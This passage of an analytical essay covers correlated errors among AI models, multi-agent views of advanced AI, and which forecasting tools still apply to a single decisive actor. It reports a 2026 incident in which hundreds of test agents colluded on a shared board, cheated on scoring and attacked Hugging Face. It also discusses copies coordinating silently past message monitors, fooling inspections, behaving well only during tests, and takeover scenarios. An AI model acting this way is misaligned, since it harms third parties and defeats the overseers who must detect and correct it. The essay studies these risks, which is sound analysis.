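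Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

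Models from different developers made only slightly less correlated errors than models from the same developer (a correlation of 0.39 versus about 0.44), and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. People's mistakes overlap too, since some questions mislead almost everyone. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations between the ratings that 13 models gave to other models' answers. Some of this agreement could reflect differences in answer quality that any competent judge would notice.

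| Source | Comparison | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Ten ratings by one model | 0.50–0.93 | 1.07–1.81 |
| Kohli | Nine models, three sets of language questions | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 models, three sets of ratings | 0.49–0.71 | At most 1.4–2.0 |

Better models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among those options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question picked the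 same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. It attributes many of these errors to a wrong option that looks attractive.

The evidence from open-ended writing is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, and answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

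In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to the same request will look alike even if they express different ideas. They found that such answers typically had similarity scores of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. But neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests. In their own data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 per cent of metaphors about time compared it to a river. They also found that changing the instructions made the answers more varied. Similarity scores like these aren't correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number.

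All these experiments gave every model or copy the same question. In ordinary use, one instance may be writing a contract while another plans a holiday, which should make their choices much less correlated. Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for the everyday decisions of a million deployed instances. It could be far below 0.39 and still matter, as the example with 0.01 shows.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

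In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored, because many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

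The agents also coordinated. When an opportunity arose at Hugging Face, hundreds of them left other projects within hours to pursue it. They split up work, shared results and developed simple rules about who owned a task and when others should hold back. Some risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments so that the "collective" could learn something.

One agent was a prominent coordinator, but no agent was in overall command. While it was active, the coordinator sent roughly 10 per cent of all the work assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20 per cent at first and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents also duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict.

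When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in, some perhaps only briefly. That rate is high, but these agents had already been cooperating for hours, mostly on ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. The rest wouldn't necessarily have refused, since many probably never found the board. One episode also isn't enough to measure the correlation between agents, which depends on how much participation varies between episodes.

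The agents' willingness to take risks for the group is weaker evidence of a shared goal than it seems, because those recruited had little to lose by helping. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, and one argued that its target had no chance of scoring anyway. Agents also didn't need to share weights to take part. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes most of the activity to one unreleased model, but roughly 5 per cent to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

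By the four tests, the group had plenty of communication, overlapping goals and partial command. It could adapt its plans as the situation changed, which the car chargers couldn't do. But it contained only a small part of the agents OpenAI had launched, and all of them were taking the same test and had reason to want the same information. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether instances that serve rival customers would abandon them for a common project. The investigators also used AI systems to analyse most of the records, so their counts are approximate.

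### The case that advanced AI will be many agents

Some researchers think that even very advanced AI will be a large collection of different agents. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the claim that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent. A company might use one service to design a chip, another to test the design and a third to order the parts, and none would have a goal beyond its own job.

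Tomašev and colleagues develop a similar idea for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI able to do any task that people routinely can. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI on its own. For example, one agent could find company filings for a financial report, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse the trends, and a fourth could assign the work and combine the results. Part of their argument is that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will often buy cheaper specialists. If AGI arrived this way, no test of a single model would reveal it, because the ability would belong to the network.

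In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) base a similar prediction on history. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of connecting people rather than from better individual brains. They expect AI agents to copy themselves to work on parts of a problem and then combine the results, in a society that includes billions of people. They also report that some reasoning models work through hard problems by simulating a debate among several points of view.

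In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) mainly argue about what would work best, rather than predict how AI will develop. They object to forecasts that treat the history of AI as leading to "one decisive actor", and they claim that varied groups are better at making discoveries. For example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for decades, but a few kept investigating bacteria, which turned out to be the cause. If everyone had thought alike, the correct explanation might have disappeared. Copies of one model are a poor substitute for such a group, because a model usually has the same blind spots when criticising its work as when producing it. Singer and Garzino Demo therefore recommend combining models with different training data and designs.

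Even if they are right about discovery, companies may not build AI that way. Running another copy of an existing model is cheaper than training a different one, and a company that wants to sell software or win a war may care more about speed than about original ideas. Patents, regulation or the price of chips could also lead AI to develop into many specialist systems, even if one general system would do better. Kohli's results also suggest that today's models are too similar to provide much of the benefit, since nine of them together were hardly better than the best one.

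In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of designing AI as a lone agent in a world that doesn't react. Once people and other AI systems respond to what an AI system does, the patterns it learned to exploit may disappear. This is a good reason to test AI systems among others that adapt, but it doesn't show that no system could achieve its goals, because a system might also learn to anticipate the responses.

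### How a crowd of agents could act as one

A world with many AI agents could still contain a dominant actor if enough of them worked together. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents may form groups with aims of their own, as people do in corporations. A corporation can sign contracts, change strategy and outlive its founders, although it consists of people with separate interests.

Copies of a model may also be easier to organise than people. They can exchange information very quickly, and they are less likely to disagree about what they want if they share the same training. One coordinator could, in principle, communicate with each of them directly. In a human organisation where every manager supervises ten people, a million workers need more than 111,000 managers in six layers, and each layer takes time and can distort the message. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that AI groups also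 avoid the personal friction that makes human teams expensive to run. They offer this as a reason to build varied research teams, but avoiding that friction would be just as helpful to a group seeking power.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports this reply. Agents that nobody had organised formed a working group within hours, but they still wasted effort and got in one another's way. Even with perfect communication, somebody has to read and act on a million reports. Similarity can also be a weakness, because an opponent who discovers how to fool one copy may be able to fool them all, which may not be true of human soldiers.

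Divided ownership, as in the earlier case of a model sold to thousands of organisations, is another obstacle to counting the copies as one actor. It disappears if one company or one army owns them all. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of actors, since a million copies under one command may be a single actor and even two copies may work against each other if they have different owners.

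### When copies decide alike

Copies might not need to communicate if they could rely on one another to reach the same decision. Philosophers study this with a version of the *prisoner's dilemma* in which two copies of a model cannot communicate. Each must choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
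| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. The copies are in separate rooms, so neither can change the other's choice. Each copy earns 2 more by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges each choice by what it should expect to happen if it makes that choice. If this copy cooperates, its twin has almost certainly cooperated too, for a payoff of 3. If it defects, its twin has almost certainly defected, for a payoff of 1. Both copies therefore cooperate, since each expects a higher payoff from doing so.

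The similarity needn't be perfect. Let $q$ be the probability that the two copies make the same choice. The expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$ for defecting, so cooperation is better by the evidential standard if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If each copy cooperates half the time overall, this means a correlation above 0.43. The correlation between repeated ratings by one model in Zhang and Martinez's study was above that level, but the average correlation between pairs of models in Kohli's study wasn't. The comparison is only a rough guide because judging answers is very different from playing this game.

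Supporters of evidential theory point out that copies that follow it end up with three times as much as copies that follow causal theory. Supporters of causal theory answer that this shows the advantage of having a cooperative twin, and that anyone who has one would do even better by defecting. They also object that evidential reasoning confuses evidence of a good result with a cause of it. If a gene caused both a love of chess and an early death, giving up chess would be a sign of a longer life but wouldn't lengthen it. The two sides disagree about whether a copy's decision is more like giving up chess in this example or more like a single choice made for both rooms.

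In a large group, much weaker correlations can matter. Suppose that each of a million copies can pay 1 to give every copy 0.00001. If all of them pay, each receives 10. A causal reasoner refuses, because its own payment brings it back only 0.00001. An evidential reasoner treats its own decision to pay as evidence that more of the others will pay. With a correlation of 0.2, it should expect about 200,000 more copies to pay than if it refused, which brings it 2. It pays whenever the correlation is above about 0.1.

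The two theories disagree here because each copy has a goal of its own, such as a high score on its own task. If both copies in the prisoner's dilemma aimed only to maximize their combined payoff, cooperating would raise that payoff whatever the other did, so causal reasoners would cooperate too. Copies that share a goal therefore don't need evidential reasoning to help one another, although they may still have to work out which of several plans the others will follow.

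A group of evidential reasoners with separate goals might act as one without messages or a leader. Anyone who monitored only their communications would miss this. But such a group would have trouble dividing up work, because identical copies in identical situations would all choose the same job unless something distinguished them, such as a task number, that they could base a rule on. The agents in the Hugging Face incident relied on tens of thousands of messages, so that case provides no evidence that current models can coordinate on anything so complicated without communicating.

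## Which reasoning tools still work when one actor is decisive

Some methods for predicting what a society will do assume that no single agent matters much, so they fail when one actor is decisive. Others still work because they rely on limits that apply to a single agent as much as to a crowd.

### Averages describe crowds, not individuals

According to the *law of demand*, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists usually derive this by assuming that people choose rationally, but in 1962 Gary Becker showed that it also holds for consumers who choose at random. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, explain his reasoning.

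In a simple version, each consumer has 100 to spend on rice and other goods. When rice costs 1 a kilo, consumers pick a quantity from 0 to 100 kilos at random, so they buy 50 on average. When the price doubles to 2, nobody can afford more than 50 kilos. Consumers now pick at random from 0 to 50, so the average falls to 25 even though none of them has thought about the price.

The law of demand is a much poorer guide to any one consumer's purchases than to the group's total. Half the time, a consumer's first purchase was above 50 kilos, so her second has to be smaller. The other half of the time, both purchases are random picks from 0 to 50, so the second is as likely to be larger as smaller. She therefore has a 25 per cent chance of buying more rice after the price doubles. For ten consumers together, the chance that total purchases rise is under 1 per cent, and for a hundred it is practically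 zero, provided they choose independently. If they were copies that always made the same choice, their total would rise 25 per cent of the time, just as it does for one consumer.

At a price of 2, nobody buys more than 50 kilos, and this prediction does hold for every individual. Becker also considered "inert" consumers, who try to keep buying what they bought before. If their purchases were spread evenly from 0 to 100 kilos, those who bought more than 50 have to cut back to 50, and the average falls to 37.5. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that the law of demand comes from people's budgets, however they make their decisions. It adds that budgets are a social institution, so other institutions could produce other economic laws. A decisive actor might escape its budget by seizing the rice or printing money.

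Debra Satz and John Ferejohn made a more general version of this point in 1994, which Protevi (2016) summarises in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. They argued that in some settings, theories of rational choice work because people's social positions leave them few options, so their psychology matters little. For example, if we know that a firm will go bankrupt unless it covers its costs, we can predict much of its behaviour without knowing anything about its manager. Other people place few constraints on a decisive actor, so predicting its behaviour depends far more on knowing what it wants and believes.

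### How competition makes survivors look rational

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how an economy can look well planned even if nobody in it plans well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they look far-sighted although they were just lucky. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be without knowing how anyone chose a road. Similarly, firms that lose money disappear, leaving those that happen to make a profit.

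To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, not the largest profit possible. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. A long run of success doesn't prove skill either. In an example he takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and in each pair one player has been ahead the whole time by luck alone.

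Milton Friedman (1953) defended the assumption that firms maximise profits against critics who had asked business people how they made decisions. He compared this method to asking eighty-year-olds to explain their long lives, and thought economists should look at what firms do instead. By his standard, an assumption is justified if it leads to accurate predictions. But as Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer point out, Becker's random consumers lead to the same prediction about demand as rational ones. The success of that prediction is therefore no evidence that consumers are rational. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* also finds this defence of rational choice weak.

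Selection requires many varied candidates, and failure has to remove the bad ones. Once an actor is decisive, no rival can bankrupt it for acting on false beliefs or following contradictory plans. Having beaten a handful of competitors to become decisive would show only that it was better than they were.

AI systems do go through another kind of selection. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, and companies drop models that perform badly. This gives some reason to expect competence at tasks like those in training. It is weaker evidence about how a system would behave with no rivals and far more power, because different traits can succeed when circumstances change.

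### Whether a capable AI must maximise expected utility

A second argument for expecting rationality doesn't depend on competition. An agent maximises *expected utility* if it gives every possible outcome a value, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent that doesn't choose this way will sometimes give something up and get nothing in return.

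Suppose an agent prefers a flat in London to one in Rome, Paris to London, and Rome to Paris, and will pay 1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with the flat in Rome and a dealer offers it London, then Paris, then Rome again, it ends up where it began but 3 poorer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, one of which rules out such cycles, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Supporters of coherence arguments conclude that a capable AI will come to behave this way, because it will notice such losses and correct whatever caused them.

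An actor with circular preferences is under less pressure to correct them when it has no rivals. A dealer who discovers the circle will keep exploiting it, but there may be nobody in a position to exploit a decisive actor. Such an actor could still waste resources by turning a port into a factory, the factory into a laboratory and the laboratory back into a port, but only if its own plans led it to make each change, since no one else would be pushing it to.

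Critics also argue that an agent can avoid such losses without maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent can't rank a painting against a violin. It might swap the painting for the violin, then swap the violin for the same painting with a scratch on it, and end up worse off. But if it followed a rule of never accepting anything worse than what it had already given up, it would refuse the scratched painting without having to rank the painting against the violin. Supporters may reply that a capable agent would find it simpler to settle the ranking than to keep track of everything it has given up, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

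Explanations based on utility can also be made to fit any behaviour, which leaves them unable to predict it. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer describe how economists can account for a gift to charity by assuming that the donor felt better for giving, so no gift could ever count against the theory. Similarly, an AI that sits idle maximises expected utility if it values sitting idle. An observer has to assume something about what the AI values before predicting what it will do. Coherence arguments give some reason to think that a capable AI will avoid obvious waste in pursuing its goals, but they don't show that those goals include money, computers or control.

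### Price-taking and trial and error

Most market models assume *price-taking*, meaning that each buyer treats the price as given. This is nearly true of a small wheat buyer but not of anyone large. Suppose that chips cost 100 each and that the price rises by 1 for every thousand a buyer orders. A buyer of 10,000 chips pays 110 for each. One more chip would cost it about 120, which is 110 for the chip itself plus 10 because the price of each of the other 10,000 rises by 0.001. Economists have standard models for buyers and sellers of this size, which can replace the price-taking ones. These models also fail if the actor can take the chips without paying.

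The economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker's random consumers react to prices but can't explain where prices come from. In a later experiment, which Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer describe, Gode and Sunder (1993) had robots make random bids and offers within a budget, and prices still approached those that theory predicts for rational traders. This result came mostly from the rules of the auction, and it again depends on no trader being able to rewrite them.

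According to an article on the economics website Econlib, Becker's argument covers only constraints that directly limit what someone can choose. A power cut limits an AI system in this way. A fine it can easily afford leaves all its options open, so whether the fine changes its behaviour depends on its goals.

Alchian pointed out that trial and error works only if the learner can compare the results of different actions and each small improvement leads towards the best position. A short-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the pile. Alchian wrote that "trial and error becomes survival or death" when the surroundings keep changing, because results then can't be compared at all.

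Methods for controlling a weak AI system may not work on a stronger one with more options, so the results aren't comparable. Mistakes with a powerful system may also be irreversible. If each attempt carries a 10 per cent chance of an irrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through ten attempts is only about 35 per cent. Trial and error works well while failures are small enough to survive, which is a good reason to study minor incidents closely.

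### Base rates for something that has never happened

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Using one requires enough cases and a good reason to call them similar. No single actor has ever taken control of the whole world, so any base rate for it must come from events that only partly resemble it.

The choice of past events can determine the estimated chance of a takeover. Under a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, if something has happened in $s$ out of $n$ cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The estimate is about 1 per cent if the cases are 100 major inventions, none of which let its owner take over the world. It is 40 per cent if the cases are the rise of humans, farming and industry, and only the first counts as a takeover. It is 75 per cent if the cases are the origin of life and the rise of human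 intelligence, and both count. With only two or three cases, the estimate depends mostly on which ones are included.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from late 2008 and their in-person debate from 2011. They disagreed about which past events to compare with advanced AI. Hanson chose earlier jumps in economic growth, including those from farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought that only the beginning of life and the appearance of human brains were comparable in scale.

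### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local and shared growth

Yudkowsky expected growth to be local, with one AI system at some point improving itself so quickly that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the gains would spread through an economy of AI systems and their owners, who would trade with and learn from one another.

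Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that builds tools that help it build better tools and keeps most of the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed creating computer tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But the team never became hugely productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

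Yudkowsky found the comparison bewildering, because Engelbart's tools didn't improve the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the improving. He accepted that this often leads nowhere. A compiler, which translates programs into faster code, can speed itself up once, but running it on itself again brings no further gains. He expected self-improvement to die out below some threshold and grow rapidly above it. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, but if each leads to 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something else stops it.

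Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would make growth local. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as unequal resources, a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and early wins that make later ones easier. He also listed conditions that narrow it, such as information leaks, shared standards, and competitors' need for one another's products. He attributed the more even spread of farming and industry mainly to such leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other conditions, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. They disagreed about which conditions would apply to AI.

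They also disagreed about how anyone could know the answer. Hanson wanted to rely on abstractions that people had already tested on known cases. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and leaves out others. To judge whether a hammer is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, it is enough to know that it is long and conducts electricity, without knowing its price or colour. For machine intelligence, he thought the best abstractions came from research on innovation and economic growth, which thousands of people had checked over decades.

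Yudkowsky replied that a new kind of event may fall outside every tested category. Before the first self-copying molecule, nothing in the history of the universe would have led an observer to expect squirrels. The observer would have had to work out what copying with occasional errors leads to. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he distinguished two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that Socrates is human and that hemlock kills humans. The other is to work out from Socrates' biochemistry what the poison will do to his nerves and muscles, which would be possible even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

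The hemlock example partly supports Hanson. The biochemical prediction is trustworthy because chemists have tested the same principles on many other molecules. Yudkowsky's theory of how "optimisation" speeds up had no comparable record in 2008, when he was fitting it to a few events in the distant past. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. But a commenter there points out that respected scholars shared badly mistaken ideas about medicine for centuries. The test should therefore be whether an idea has led to predictions that could have failed, not how long experts have used it.

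### How their predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after the release of GPT-4, compares what the two men expected with what happened.

| Subject | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Closer, according to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts | A dead end | A promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| Computer simulations of human brains | Later than AI | Slightly more likely to come before AI | Yudkowsky so far |
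| Computing power | Less important than better algorithms | A main source of progress | Hanson |
| One project's improvements | Little use to other projects | Useful to other projects | Hanson |
| What one AI has learned | Hard to pass to another AI | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Accumulated human knowledge | A good design could skip much of it | Very important | Unclear |

The evidence on the last subject is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky saw this as a victory for his view. But GPT-4 and similar models, which are far more general, learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

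The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall, but some readers disputed its scoring. One commenter argued that language models still can't pass what they have learned directly to each other, and that developers mostly retrain new systems from scratch. AI agents have since begun to share findings in ordinary messages, as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. This isn't the direct transfer the commenter had in mind. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly right to expect short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson was clearly right to expect large projects that sell their output to the world.

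Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power matters most for his local takeoff scenario. He guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, so a system in somebody's basement might overtake everyone. A system that needs a huge data centre couldn't start in a basement. But expensive computers also reduce the number of competitors, and Hanson himself lists unequal resources among the things that let a winner get far ahead.

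Growth has been widely shared so far, since the leading developers have stayed within months of one another. This supports Hanson's choice of abstractions for a period in which people do most of the research, ideas leak and companies sell what they make. As long as those conditions last, economic models deserve more trust than untested theories of self-improvement. Yudkowsky's central prediction is about what happens once AI does most of the research itself, and nothing in the table tests it directly. If a project stopped publishing, selling and hiring but kept improving quickly, the case for using economic models would be much weaker.

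### Tools that need only one or two agents

*Individual decision theory* predicts what an agent will do from its goals, beliefs and options. It becomes more useful as an actor becomes decisive because analysts don't have to predict who will form alliances, as with a currency trader who holds the whole market. But all three inputs have to be right. Even a clear goal such as "gain resources" doesn't specify how much risk the agent will accept. Given a choice between 100 for certain and an even chance of 250 or nothing, a cautious agent takes the 100, while one that cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble, which averages 125.

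A more capable agent may also find options that the observer has missed. A beginner can't reliably predict a strong chess program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the beginner can predict that the program will win. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent of the available points. Predicting the winner this way requires a known goal and a contest that rewards skill. The prediction would be wrong if someone had set the program to lose. It would also fail for noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw against the best program. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI to get its way is therefore assuming that politics, war or business is more like chess than noughts and crosses.

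*Two-party game theory* treats the actor as one player and everyone else as the other. Suppose an AI gains 10 if it breaks a rule unnoticed and loses 90 if an inspector catches it. Inspecting 10 per cent of the time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the gain is 1,000, inspectors have to check about 92 per cent of the time. If the AI can also fool half of all inspections, even constant checking won't deter it.

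The model also treats "everyone else" as one player, when they are many governments, companies and people who may not act together. And it assumes they can still penalize the AI after it cheats. If successful cheating would make the AI decisive, nobody could impose the loss of 90 afterwards, so the inspectors would have to catch the cheating before it succeeded. Game theory is most useful while the other side can still affect the outcome.

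*Physical and resource limits* hold whatever the actor wants and however clever it is. The intruders at Bremanger couldn't release more water than the reservoir held. But limits that nobody can break are often too loose to rule much out. A signal takes at least about 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York, which hardly restrains an actor whose opponents need a day to arrange a meeting. Tighter limits, such as the time it takes to build a factory, depend on current technology, which a more capable actor might improve.

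*Worst-case analysis* assumes that the actor will do the most harmful thing it can, so the analyst does not need to know its goals. Suppose that keeping a system off the internet is worth 10, while connecting it is worth 100 if its goals are good and −1,000 if they are bad. Under worst-case analysis, the system stays offline even if the chance of bad goals is one in a million. Under expected-value maximisation, it is connected if that chance is below about 8 per cent. The cautious rule makes sense when nobody can estimate the odds and the loss is permanent. If applied everywhere, it would forbid almost any use of AI, and it offers little guidance when every option could end in disaster. It also covers only the harms that somebody has thought of.

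*Direct study of the actor's goals* could supply what decision theory and game theory lack. Researchers can examine how developers trained a system and test it in many situations. They can also try to interpret its internal workings, but the methods are not yet reliable. Friedman's advice to watch what firms do applies here too, since an AI's description of its own motives may be wrong or dishonest. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its rate of bad behaviour in similar situations is probably below 0.3 per cent, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. More seriously, no test can give a system real power over the world, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends.

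### Where tools for crowds still apply

Until an actor becomes decisive, it has to buy chips, find customers and obey laws that others can enforce, so market models and past experience with new technologies remain useful. This is also when people have the best chance of changing what happens next.

A decisive actor usually deals with many other people, and their average behavior can still be predictable. Suppose one company controls all the rice and will set the price at either 1 or 2. A million of Becker's consumers will buy very close to 50 kilos each on average at a price of 1, and 25 at a price of 2. Averaging removes nearly all the uncertainty about the consumers, but the company's choice remains just as uncertain. To forecast total sales, an economist would need to study the company's plans and could largely ignore individual shoppers' habits.

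The same tools can apply inside an actor that consists of many copies. It could have a thousand copies try different plans on a small scale and keep the best plan, which would restore the selection and trial and error it lost by having no rivals. Averaging the copies' estimates would also reduce errors, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. An outside observer could use averages to predict the copies' routine work, but not a change that a single command makes in all of them at once.

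| Tool | What it needs | Status for a decisive actor |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Many agents whose choices are largely independent | Fails for the actor, works for the crowd around it |
| Selection by competition | Many different candidates, and failure that removes the bad ones | Fails once the actor has no effective rivals |
| Coherence arguments | An agent that notices its losses and corrects them | Partly survive, but don't reveal its goals |
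| Price-taking | Traders too small to move the price | Fails, though models of large traders work while it still has to pay |
| Trial and error | Comparable results and mistakes that people can survive | Works for small failures, fails for irreversible ones |
| Base rates | Enough past cases that are alike in the ways that matter | Weak, because the answer depends on which cases to count |
| Individual decision theory | Knowledge of the actor's goals, beliefs and options | Survives, but those are hard to know |
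| Two-party game theory | Another side that can act together and still affect the outcome | Works until the actor can ignore the other side |
| Physical and resource limits | Limits that the actor can't remove | Survive, but are often too loose to help |
| Worst-case analysis | A list of what the actor could do | Survives, but can forbid too much and miss unknown dangers |
| Study of the actor's goals | Tests or measurements that reveal how it would use power | Survives and matters more, but current methods are unreliable |
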